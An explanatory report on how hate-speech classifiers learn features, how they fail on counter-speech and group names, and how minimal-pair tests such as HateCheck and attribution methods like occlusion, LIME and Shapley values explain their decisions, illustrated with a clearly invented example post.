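# Explaining Hate-Speech Classifiers: Whether Their Learned Features Match Human Concepts, and What Follows for Appeals

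## What a hate-speech classifier learns and what explaining it means

A hate-speech classifier is a program that scores how strongly a piece of text resembles hate speech. Social-media companies run classifiers on far more posts than their staff could read. Each company sets a threshold and either removes posts that score above it or sends them to a human moderator. Engineers build a classifier by collecting posts that people have already labelled and running a training procedure that adjusts the program until its scores agree with the labels, so no one writes out its criteria. A *feature* is anything in the text or inside the program that moves the score, whether or not anyone has a word for it. A *concept* is a category that people use when they apply a rule, such as "attack on a protected group". When its features don't match these concepts, a classifier can be right on most posts and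 still make errors that no reader of the rule would expect.

In an invented example, a user posts "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." A hate-speech classifier scores the post 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the platform removes it, as it does every post that scores above 0.80. Almost any reader would see that the writer is defending immigrants. The post is *counter-speech*, which means speech that objects to hate, often by repeating its words. The writer, the moderator who handles the complaint and the engineer who maintains the classifier would all like to know what produced the score.

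### From the post to the removal

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, describe a typical design. It adds a small classifying step to the end of BERT, a language network that Google's researchers first trained on general text. Software splits the post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker in front. Each token becomes a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. A stack of layers then recomputes the vectors, with each layer mixing in information from the other tokens. After a few layers, the vector for "disgusting" in "immigrants are disgusting" can differ a good deal from its vector in a sentence with "stop calling". The classifying step uses only the marker's final vector. It multiplies that vector's numbers by learned weights and sums the results into two totals, *h* for hate and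 *n* for not hate.

The usual way to turn the two totals into a score between 0 and 1 is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(h − n)),

so the score depends only on the gap between them. In the running example a score of 0.91 corresponds to a gap of about 2.31, and the threshold of 0.80 to a gap of about 1.39 (all four numbers are invented or follow from invented ones). To account for the removal, someone has to find out what carried the gap past 1.39.

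Someone at the platform chose the threshold, weighing missed hate speech against wrongly removed posts; the network did not learn it. With a threshold of 0.95 (also invented), the same classifier would have left the post alone. The post's writer could therefore complain that the classifier scored the post badly or that the platform set the threshold too low, and an account of the network's features bears only on the first complaint. The score of 0.91 can be read as a 91 percent chance that the post is hateful only if the developers have compared scores with outcomes and found that they match.

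### What training rewards

In most labelling projects, several people judge each post and the project keeps only the majority's answer, which hides how often they disagreed. Training then computes a penalty for each post, commonly −log *p*, where *p* is the share of the score that the classifier gave to the correct label. The classifier gave "not hate" a share of 0.09 for the running post, so if the annotators chose that label, the penalty is about 2.4 (these numbers are again invented). Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to millions of weights to lower the average penalty.

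That formula doesn't take into account why a network gives a post a particular score. Suppose one network gives the post a low score because it detects the objection in "stop calling", and another gives it the same low score because posts opening with "You have to" happened to be harmless in the training data. Both receive the same penalty on this post. Training keeps whichever pattern lowers the average penalty on the training posts, and the wrong pattern is often easier to learn.

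The way researchers gather data makes this worse. Hate speech is rare in ordinary conversation, so they search for keywords or draw on sites with a lot of it. Kennedy and colleagues used 24,353 training posts from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, of which 2,027 counted as hate. (They labeled a post as hate if it fell into either of two categories, degradation or calls for violence, so the label was not itself a majority vote.) In data like these, the name of a minority group alone predicts the label fairly well. To test how much the classifier relied on such names, Kennedy and colleagues ran it on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mentioned these groups and that they assumed contained no hate speech except in quotation. The BERT classifier got 77.8 percent of them right, flagging more than one article in five. One flagged sentence reported on ethnic hatred among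 Africans.

When the researchers tried to fix the problem by removing 25 group names from both training and test sentences, accuracy on the news articles rose to 89.8 percent, but the F1 score on Gab posts fell from 67.9 to 63.4. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. The drop suggests that the names carry information the task needs, and that the fault lay in how the classifier combined them with their context. These figures are from 2020 and cover one generation of network, so they should not be read as error rates for systems in use today. The incentive behind them remains, however, wherever training still scores a classifier on labels alone.

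### Features and the concepts in a rule

Researchers use "feature" to mean at least three things. Often they mean a word in the input, such as "immigrants" or "disgusting". People who study the inside of networks mean a direction. If a vector of several hundred numbers is a point in a space, a direction is a particular weighted mix of those numbers, and the classifier's score may rise as the point moves along it. A direction might match something a person would call contempt for a group, or it might match no concept that has a name. Sometimes a feature is a pattern across the data, for instance that posts with both a group name and a word of disgust usually carry the hate label. Finding such a pattern requires counting across the whole collection of posts.

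The running example may involve all three: the data contain the pattern, training turns it into a direction in the network, and the words "immigrants" and "disgusting" move the network's representation of this post in that direction. Identifying the two words would not show what activates the direction in other posts.

A moderator applying a written rule considers different things. The first is the protected group. Whether immigrants count as one depends on the policy document, so the moderator can't tell from the post alone. The second is the attack, here the claim that people are disgusting. The moderator also considers the speaker's stance and whether the words are quoted. This writer rejects the claim and is reporting someone else's words, without quotation marks, as people mostly do online. Rules often also allow reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves.

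Some of these concepts are easier to approximate from text than others. A list of words can identify most group names, but stance and quotation depend on how the parts of a sentence relate to each other. "You have to start calling immigrants disgusting" differs from the running post by one word and has the opposite meaning, yet a classifier that mostly adds up word weights would give the two nearly the same score. Whether a slur is reclaimed depends mainly on who is speaking, which the text may not reveal. A classifier that receives only the text therefore cannot have a feature that matches this concept exactly. It can at best use a proxy, perhaps the friendliness of the surrounding words.

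### Two ways for a classifier to defy understanding

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) is an influential account of why machine-learning systems are hard to understand. Burrell sets aside corporate secrecy and the public's inability to read code, and concentrates on an obstacle that would remain without them. Machine learning optimises over a very large number of dimensions at once, while people reason at a smaller scale and look for meaning. She calls this mismatch the form of opacity particular to machine learning.

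Her example is a spam filter that records which words from a fixed vocabulary appear in an email and gives each word a weight learned in training. A person who gets a letter about a foreign fortune in need of a helpful stranger recognises the familiar story of an advance-fee scam. The filter has no representation of that story and only adds up the weights of words, many of them quite ordinary. Anyone can print out the weights, but they don't resemble a reason that a person would give for distrusting the letter.

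Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, build on Burrell's taxonomy and distinguish two previously conflated properties that make models hard to understand. A model is *inscrutable* when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent" that nobody can inspect them in practice. Their minimal test is whether a person can simulate the model by working out in their head what output a given input will produce. Several mathematical properties make this harder, including a large number of variables and effects that change direction. For example, the word "disgusting" might raise the score in one sentence and barely affect it, or even lower it, in another. A model is *nonintuitive* when people can see which relationships it uses but cannot give a sensible explanation of why those relationships should matter.

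Inscrutability and nonintuitiveness can occur separately. Burrell's filter is fairly readable one word at a time, and much of what puzzles readers about it is closer to nonintuitiveness. A BERT classifier is inscrutable, and its features may also turn out to be nonintuitive once someone extracts them. Selbst and Barocas mention in a footnote that some networks build features with no equivalent in human cognition, but they give the problem little weight because experts choose the inputs to credit scores by hand. The problem deserves far more weight for hate-speech classifiers, because the network learns its own features from raw text.

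The remedy for inscrutability is a usable description of the rules, while the remedy for nonintuitiveness is an account of why the rules are what they are. Suppose the platform's engineers can prove that the running post scored 0.91 because a group name and a word of disgust appeared together. The writer now understands the rule but still has good reason to be angry about it. The writer still doesn't know who chose the training posts, whether the annotators' instructions mentioned counter-speech, or why the cutoff is 0.80. Selbst and Barocas argue that documentation of such choices is the way to judge a model whose rules are not self-explanatory. A later philosophical paper, *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, makes a roughly parallel distinction between opacity in how a trained network gets from input to output and opacity in how training produced that network.

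A clear description of a classifier's rule sometimes lets anyone with common sense see that the rule is bad, but intuition is not reliable enough to make documentation unnecessary. Selbst and Barocas discuss an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a flaw that anyone can grasp at once. They also admit that while writing they disagreed about which animal had stood in the snow, and that the story would have been equally convincing the other way round. People easily come up with such stories and are poor at noticing when they are false. Someone who learns that the word "immigrants" raised the score may immediately conclude that the classifier is biased, but a classifier cannot apply a rule about attacks on groups without detecting that a group is mentioned.

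### What counts as an explanation, and what makes one true

A *local* explanation accounts for one decision, and a *global* explanation describes how the model behaves in general. Generalizing from a local explanation is risky because people naturally assume that the reasons for one removal apply to similar posts, but a complex model may classify those posts for quite different reasons.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. *Post hoc* methods add an explanation afterwards by probing or approximating a finished model. Other models have the explanation built in, either because the steps that produce the decision are simple enough to read or because the output includes reasons. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, argue that lawmakers who want transparency get very little from post hoc explanations and should prefer interpretable models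 where these are suitable, even if they are somewhat less accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified. Their example is attention weights, numbers inside a network that many researchers took as a direct view of its reasoning until later work cast doubt on this. The objection applies with some force to hate-speech classifiers that print a reason beside each verdict, including large language models that receive the written policy along with the post.

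Such a verification should establish *faithfulness*, which is how accurately the explanation describes what the model relied on. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find the explanation, or how closely it agrees with the reasons they would give. An explanation can have either one without the other. If the platform added a second program trained to imitate human explanations, it might produce "this post uses dehumanising language about immigrants". A busy moderator would probably accept this because it sounds like policy, but nothing in the way the program works ties the sentence to the computation that gave 0.91. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case where a decision has legal consequences, because it leads people to trust a process that it does not describe.

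They also think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, than whether it is faithful. Any explanation simplifies, so it will always diverge from the model on some inputs, and critics will always find them. A method could do well on plain insults and badly on posts like the running example, where one phrase reverses another. Recent work has kept this framework. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the graded view and adds that a check is worthless unless it could show the explanation to be wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem", because researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, and the indirect measures they use rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

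Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, distinguish two things that even a faithful explanation can mean by calling a word "important". A word has high *necessity* if changing it would usually change the decision. It has high *sufficiency* if keeping it would usually preserve the decision, whatever happened to the other words. In their example "I hate women", the word "women" ought to have fairly high necessity, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, and low sufficiency, since merely mentioning women is harmless. The same distinction clarifies the role of "immigrants" in the running example post. If the word is necessary for the high score, the classifier may be doing just what the rule requires. If it is close to sufficient, the classifier is wrongly treating the mention of immigrants as nearly enough for a high score,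 and the writer has a real grievance.

### Who needs the explanation

Facchini and Termine treat a system's opacity as relative to its users and their purposes. This seems right for content moderation, where at least three parties want different things.

The developer has to find and repair recurring faults. When the classifier wrongly removes one counter-speech post, the developer needs to know whether it fails on counter-speech in general, which requires faithful explanations that hold across many posts. How reasonable those explanations sound hardly matters, because a strange, unexpected feature may be the most valuable thing to find.

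The moderator has to decide, often quickly, whether to overrule a particular score, so it helps to know when the classifier is likely to be wrong. An explanation can help with this without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would make them suspicious, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. A moderator who also had to write down why the post was removed, and relied on these highlights, would be giving a made-up reason.

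Users need to be able to contest a decision, and counterfactual explanations, though popular, fall short for this purpose. Such an explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to a different result, for example that the post would have stayed up without the word "disgusting". Selbst and Barocas object that this advice takes the decision as given and shifts responsibility for a bad outcome onto the person who suffered it. Rather than tips on phrasing, the writer of the post in the running example wants to show that the rule against attacking immigrants does not cover someone who objects to such attacks. To argue that, she needs to know which rule the platform applied, what in her post it took for a violation, and whether anything in the process took her stance into account.

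## Testing the classifier with controlled sentences

Anyone who can submit text to a classifier and read the result can learn a lot about whether its scores reflect the writer's stance, even without access to its internals. The tester changes one thing in a sentence and compares the scores of the two versions, which are called a *minimal pair*. One pair is weak evidence, but a few hundred, sorted by what they test, give a separate error rate for each distinction in the rule.

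### From a written rule to pairs of sentences

The tester begins by listing the distinctions that the rule depends on. A rule against attacks on protected groups depends at least on whether the target is such a group, whether the text contains an attack, and whether the writer makes the attack or objects to it. For each distinction, the tester writes pairs of sentences that differ in that respect and as little else as possible, and labels every sentence before running the classifier. Some changes should alter the decision. For example, replacing "immigrants" with "accountants" in "Immigrants are disgusting" produces a sentence that most hate-speech rules don't cover. The same swap should not alter the decision on the running example post, because its writer objects to the attack.

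The classifier might score the running post and three variants as follows. All the scores are invented, and the gap between the hate and not-hate totals is calculated from them.

| Sentence | Change | Correct label | Score | Gap | Result at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting. | none | not hate | 0.91 | 2.31 | removed |
| You have to stop calling accountants disgusting. | group changed | not hate | 0.38 | −0.49 | left up |
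| You have to call immigrants disgusting. | "stop" removed | hate | 0.94 | 2.75 | removed |
| You have to stop calling immigrants newcomers. | insult replaced | not hate | 0.22 | −1.27 | left up |

The classifier gets three of the four decisions right, but a tester who looked only at that total would miss the fault. Removing "stop" reverses the meaning of the post but changes the gap by only 0.44. Changing the group moves it by 2.80, and replacing the insult moves it by 3.58. A real classifier with these scores would seem to react to a group name together with an insult, and hardly at all to the objection. The gap is better than the score for these comparisons because a score close to 1 can't rise much further.

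The inference is still uncertain because the paired sentences differ in more than the distinction being tested. "Accountants" differs from "immigrants" in legal status, but it probably also appears next to insults far less often in the training data. Removing "stop" also meant changing "calling" to "call". Testers deal with this by writing many pairs for each distinction, in varied wording. They also need both hateful and harmless sentences, since a classifier that flags nothing gets every harmless sentence right.

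Scoring whole pairs of sentences adds little to what the accuracies on each half already show. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, counted a pair as correct only when a model got both halves right. If errors on the two halves were independent, the share of correct pairs would equal the product of the two accuracies. On film reviews that people had minimally edited to reverse the opinion, one model had accuracies of 0.955 and 0.920. The product was 0.879, and the observed share of correct pairs was 0.877. Across all the models and sets of pairs, the observed share never differed from the product by more than 0.008.

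### HateCheck

The wording of the running post comes from HateCheck, a public set of English test sentences (the user, the platform and the scores are invented). To build it, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (*HateCheck*, 2020) listed 59 things a classifier should be able to do, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. One interviewee said the system picks up posts by people who quote a hateful remark to call out its author. The researchers kept 29 of the 59 items. They dropped those that needed context beyond a single text and those, such as humour, where people disagreed about what is hateful.

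Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones. Most of the sentences come from templates with a slot for the group, which the researchers filled with women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, with five judging each of the 3,901 sentences. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label in 99.4 percent of cases. The researchers removed the 22 sentences without that level of agreement, along with everything else from the same templates, which left 3,728. Because agreement was so high, a classifier's errors are hard to excuse as differences of opinion, but HateCheck also leaves out the cases on which moderators would disagree.

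Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers in December 2020 and January 2021. Two were BERT networks they had trained on different collections of tweets. The other two were commercial services, Perspective from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table gives the percentage of sentences each classifier got right.

| Test (number of sentences) | BERT, 24,783 tweets | BERT, 99,996 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
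|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate: very negative descriptions of a group (140) | 88.6 | 84.3 | 95.7 | 0.0 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate (173) | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate (141) | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Reclaimed slurs (81) | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Neutral statements that name a group (126) | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |

The post used as this report's running example falls under the test for counter-speech that refers to hate. Perspective caught nearly every sentence like "immigrants are disgusting", but it was also wrong on more than four in five of the sentences objecting to such remarks. It handled neutral statements that mention a group fairly well, so the mention of a group can't explain most of its errors on counter-speech. SiftNinja's good results on counter-speech mean very little, because it flagged almost nothing, including only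 9.0 percent of the hateful sentences.

The two BERT networks share a design, but their results on neutral statements differ by nearly 40 points, which suggests that the difference comes from the training data. Further evidence is that the network trained on the smaller collection of tweets correctly classified 34.9 percent of the template sentences about women, compared with roughly 70 percent of the same sentences about each other group.

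*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) applies the method to ten languages, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) applies it to languages of Southeast Asia, including Singlish. Both leave out reclaimed slurs, which often have no direct equivalent in other languages, so neither adds to the English evidence on whether classifiers distinguish reclaimed uses of slurs from hateful ones.

### Language models on the same sentences

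The figures from 2020 are out of date, because many researchers now give a large language model a short instruction and a post and ask for a label, with no special training on hate speech. Results depend heavily on the model. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports error rates on HateCheck for three open models, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. Llama-3 was wrong on 94 percent of the counter-speech that quotes hate and 80 percent of the counter-speech that refers to it. The figures were 77 and 42 percent for Mistral, and 85 and 69 percent for Flan-T5. Llama-3 was wrong on only 8 percent of neutral statements about groups, so it had mostly learned not to label a post hateful just because it names a group.

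Wang and Song ran HateCheck in late September 2026 on four newer models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and on harmless sentences) between 0.953 and 0.966. MiniMax misclassified 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate in order to challenge it, an accuracy of 84 percent, compared with 16 percent for Perspective. Its stated reasons often identified the words as a quotation but still classified them as hateful.

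This is a large improvement, but Wang and Song tested only four models, all from Chinese companies. HateCheck's sentences and labels have also been public for years, so a recent model may well have been trained on them, which would inflate its overall score. That concern applies much less to the remaining errors, which follow a pattern.

To isolate the effect of the group's name, Wang and Song used the 421 templates that HateCheck fills with all seven groups. For each template they scored a mistake as 1 and a correct answer as 0, and then computed

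excess error for a group = average over templates of (error for that group − mean error for the other six).

The rest of the sentence is identical, so a positive figure means the name caused extra mistakes. On hateful sentences, the excess for women was 8.3 percentage points with Hy4, 4.4 with DeepSeek and 1.6 with GLM. Hy4 explained "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence about trans people an attack on a group. Its stated reasons differed in this way in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the sentence about women but caught it for other groups. Wang and Song treat these reasons as the model's stated criterion and don't assume they are faithful. When Hy4 missed a hateful sentence, it also tended to miss the misspelled version, with a correlation of 0.55 between errors on the two.

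To make the instruction clearer, Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. The excess for women fell to 6.7 points with Hy4 and to 2.6 with DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition also raised Hy4's excess of missed hate against immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It mentions national or ethnic origin but not immigration status. Hy4's output gave the explanation that immigrants were not on the list, although HateCheck's creators had counted them under national origin. A classifier that applied the list as Hy4 did might well not have flagged the running post or the insults its writer was answering.

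Some apparent errors depend on how the test defines hate speech. All four models got the same 26 sentences wrong, when about three would be expected by chance. Of these, 24 were abuse of individuals or of groups that the definition does not cover, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels them as not hateful, but a platform that also bans personal abuse would want them flagged. Anyone testing a platform's classifier therefore has to label the sentences according to that platform's policy.

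### Features that should not count

An error rate on counter-speech shows that the classifier fails there, but not which feature misled it. To find that out, researchers vary the suspected feature and keep everything else the same.

Researchers first used controlled sentences to test how classifiers respond to the names of groups. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw tested an early Perspective classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) recounts that the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" because "gay" had appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments. Later, Kennedy and colleagues used word-level explanations to reduce this kind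 of reliance on group names, after their own classifier flagged news articles for naming minority groups.

The fault persisted for years after it was discovered. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw between March and August 2024. The audit swapped 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones, producing 25,738 pairs from Dixon's templates and 9,190 from real posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts. Terms for Latin Americans often scored lower than "white", so the services did not raise scores for every minority group. OpenAI's service showed the least bias.

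The same audit shows why it helps to swap terms as well as measure error rates. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 machine-written sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Its error rates on harmless sentences about Muslims were also extreme, yet swapping the terms for Muslims changed its scores much less than the researchers had expected. They suspected that other words, such as "Islam", were responsible. An auditor who had looked only at the error rates would have blamed the terms for Muslims instead.

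The language models of 2026 seem to over-flag group names only slightly, at least in template sentences. Wang and Song found one clear case: GLM wrongly flagged harmless sentences about Black people 3.6 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups (95 percent interval, 0.2 to 7.8). The gap looked much bigger when the sentences were not matched across groups. In the full test, GLM wrongly flagged 13 harmless sentences about Black people, and 8 of them contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

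Dialect is harder to test with paired sentences, because rewriting a sentence in another dialect changes many words at once and perhaps the tone. Researchers have instead compared large collections of posts. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that surface markers of African American English correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive as other tweets.

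Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, then ran all five on tweets by people whose language, according to a statistical model based on census areas, was typical of either Black or white Americans. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers put the Black-aligned tweets into a negative category significantly more often. One classifier marked 4.9 percent of them as hate, compared with 1.9 percent of the white-aligned tweets. No one had labelled these tweets for hate, so the classifiers could in principle have been picking up a real difference in content. Davidson and colleagues thought this unlikely, since African Americans are more often the targets of racist abuse than the source of it. When they compared only tweets that contained the same offensive keyword, the difference shrank in most cases but did not disappear.

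Part of the problem lies with the annotators. They were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them it was probably in African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a later finding by Sap's group that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way.

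How far this persists is uncertain. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues read 928 texts that the five services had wrongly flagged and attributed between 1 and 7 percent of each service's errors to dialect. So the effect had not disappeared by 2024, but these figures are shares of the errors, not the rate at which a service flags posts in the dialect, so they can't be compared with the figures from 2019. The HateCheck results for current language models don't answer the question either, because HateCheck does not test dialect.

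Classifiers can also learn incidental patterns that come from how researchers collected the data. One of the five datasets that Davidson and colleagues used consists of 16,849 tweets collected by searching for seventeen terms. Most of the tweets labelled sexist concern an Australian television show, and most of those labelled racist are anti-Muslim. A classifier could score well on held-out tweets from this dataset by recognising the show. It could also recognise the writers by their phrasing, because a very small number of people wrote most of the abusive tweets, as Michael Wiegand and colleagues pointed out in 2019. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues report that these few people wrote 70 percent of the sexist tweets and 90 percent of the racist ones.

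There is no reason to expect a language model that works only from a written instruction to inherit the quirks of that collection. A platform that trains a classifier on its own labelled posts may well introduce new quirks, and outsiders who cannot see the data won't know which topics to test. Engineers inside the company can check by writing harmless sentences on the topics that dominate the hateful examples, or by holding back all posts by certain authors from training.

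### What a pass leaves open

HateCheck's sentences average fewer than nine words and stand alone, whereas real posts often ramble, reply to other posts, and mix mockery with argument. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness, and that developers still need to test it on real hate speech.

A classifier can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Suppose the platform's engineers respond to the complaint about the running post by adding several hundred sentences containing "stop calling" to the training data, all labelled "not hate". (Röttger and colleagues suggest adding training examples of counter-speech, but note that these could introduce new biases.) The classifier might then pass all 141 sentences in the relevant test, whether it had learned to recognise an objection or only to lower the score whenever "stop calling" appears.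 The sentence "You have to stop calling immigrants human" would help to show which, because it contains the same phrase but is hateful. If its score also falls, the classifier has learned to respond to the phrase. Each such sentence can rule out only one shortcut that somebody has already thought of. Researchers have also reused HateCheck sentences to measure *false global sufficiency*, in which a classifier treats a concept as enough for the label in every context when it is not.

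### Access, and the end of Perspective

These tests require running sentences through the classifier. The platform's engineers can do this whenever they want, using the platform's actual threshold. The writer of the example post could only publish variants and watch which ones are removed. She wouldn't see their scores, and the removals would add violations to her account.

Outside researchers have mostly tested services that anyone could query, above all Perspective, which has been free since 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active only until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests after February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

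They also describe why Perspective was poorly suited to careful testing. Jigsaw retrained the model without giving it version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts on a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. A tester who ran one half of a minimal pair before such an update and the other half after it would have been comparing two different classifiers. Outsiders could measure that Perspective over-flagged African American English, but they could not establish why, because Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were or what it told them in practice.

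Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. People can use the archive to recheck old findings, but not to score new sentences. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its makers warn that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model without notice and keep the same name. Testers can keep a fixed copy of an open model such as Llama Guard and give it the platform's actual rule as part of the input. The results then depend on the exact wording of that rule, so testers have to record it with the scores.

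## Finding the words behind a single decision

Controlled sentences show how a classifier treats a kind of post, such as counter-speech that refers to hate. But the writer in the running example wants to know what in her seven words produced the score of 0.91. Several methods address this by producing an *attribution*, a number for each word that measures how much the word contributed to the score.

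To measure a word's contribution, a method has to compare the post with a version that lacks the word, and there are many ways to remove a word. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every method makes assumptions about how to do this, and that an attribution is meaningful only relative to those assumptions.

Eight invented scores are enough to compare some of the methods on the example post. Suppose an engineer keeps "You have to" and "calling" in place and scores the post with every combination of "immigrants", "disgusting" and "stop" blanked out, from none to all three, replacing each missing word with BERT's own blank marker.

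| | Neither word kept | "immigrants" kept | "disgusting" kept | Both kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" blanked out | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| "stop" kept | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.91 |

Only the versions in the last column exceed the removal threshold of 0.80, and the two rows are almost the same.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one word at a time and records how far the score falls:

occlusion value of a word = score of the whole post − score without that word.

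For "immigrants" this gives 0.91 − 0.43 = 0.48, for "disgusting" 0.91 − 0.13 = 0.78, and for "stop" 0.91 − 0.93 = −0.02. The method correctly shows that this classifier barely responds to "stop", the word that makes the post counter-speech. But if a moderator sees only "immigrants" and "disgusting" highlighted, the explanation looks the same as one for a post that attacked immigrants.

The three values add up to 1.24, which is more than the score itself. "Immigrants" and "disgusting" raise the score much more together than separately, and removing either one eliminates their joint effect, so occlusion counts that effect twice. Occlusion also undercounts the effect of redundant words. If a post called a group both "disgusting" and "vile", removing one insult might leave the score high because of the other, so both would appear unimportant.

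The answer also depends on what replaces the missing word. In the controlled test of this post, replacing "immigrants" with "accountants" gave a score of 0.38, and replacing "disgusting" with "newcomers" gave 0.22. The two words' values would then be 0.53 and 0.69, and the gap between them would shrink from 0.30 to 0.16. Deleting a word leaves broken sentences such as "You have to stop calling disgusting", and the score may change just because the text has become strange. Using a blank marker only partly fixes this because, as Balkır and colleagues point out, the marker appears often in BERT's general training but not in its later training on labelled posts. If BERT fills the blank, it often predicts the original word, which makes predictable words seem not to matter.

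### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", replaces the classifier with a much simpler model that imitates it near one post. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. The software makes thousands of copies of the post with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model

g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …,

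where each z is 1 if the copy keeps that word and 0 if not. The fitted weights w are the attributions. They are the values that minimise

Σ π(z) × (classifier's score for z − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²).

D is the distance between the copy and the original post, so copies that keep most of the words get more weight. The user chooses the width σ, which determines how quickly the weight falls as D grows.

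The eight scores show how much σ can matter. If all eight versions count equally, the best-fitting weights are 0.285 for "immigrants", 0.585 for "disgusting" and −0.015 for "stop". If σ is very small, only the full post and the versions with one word missing affect the fit, and the weights become the occlusion values, 0.48, 0.78 and −0.02. Changing σ can therefore raise the attribution for "immigrants" by about two-thirds without any change to the classifier.

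A linear model also has no term for words that act together. With equal weighting, its prediction for each of the eight scores is off by about 0.1, and it predicts 0.815 for the full post. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly nonlinear even close to the post. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the user the result.

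LIME limits the explanation to a fixed number of words, so "stop" would drop off the list if the limit were two. It also samples at random, so each run draws different copies, and a value as small as −0.015 could easily change sign between runs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

LIME can still expose major faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. The explanation for one message listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. Even without precise weights, a reader can see that the classifier would fail on messages from other sources.

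### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are words and the winnings are the rise in the score from the blanked-out post to the full one. A word's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time.

Three words have six orders. "Immigrants" comes first in two of them and adds 0.10 each time. It comes directly after "disgusting" in one and adds 0.48, directly after "stop" in one and adds 0.08, and last in two, adding 0.48 each time. The average is 1.72 / 6 = 0.287. The same calculation gives 0.587 for "disgusting" and −0.013 for "stop". In general, for M words,

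φ(i) = Σ [ |A|! (M − |A| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(A with i) − f(A) ],

where the sum runs over every set A of words that leaves out word i, and f is the classifier's score when only the words in the brackets remain.

The three values sum to 0.86, the difference between 0.91 and 0.05. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that combine it with two other properties: absent words receive zero, and a word's value never falls when the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other words.

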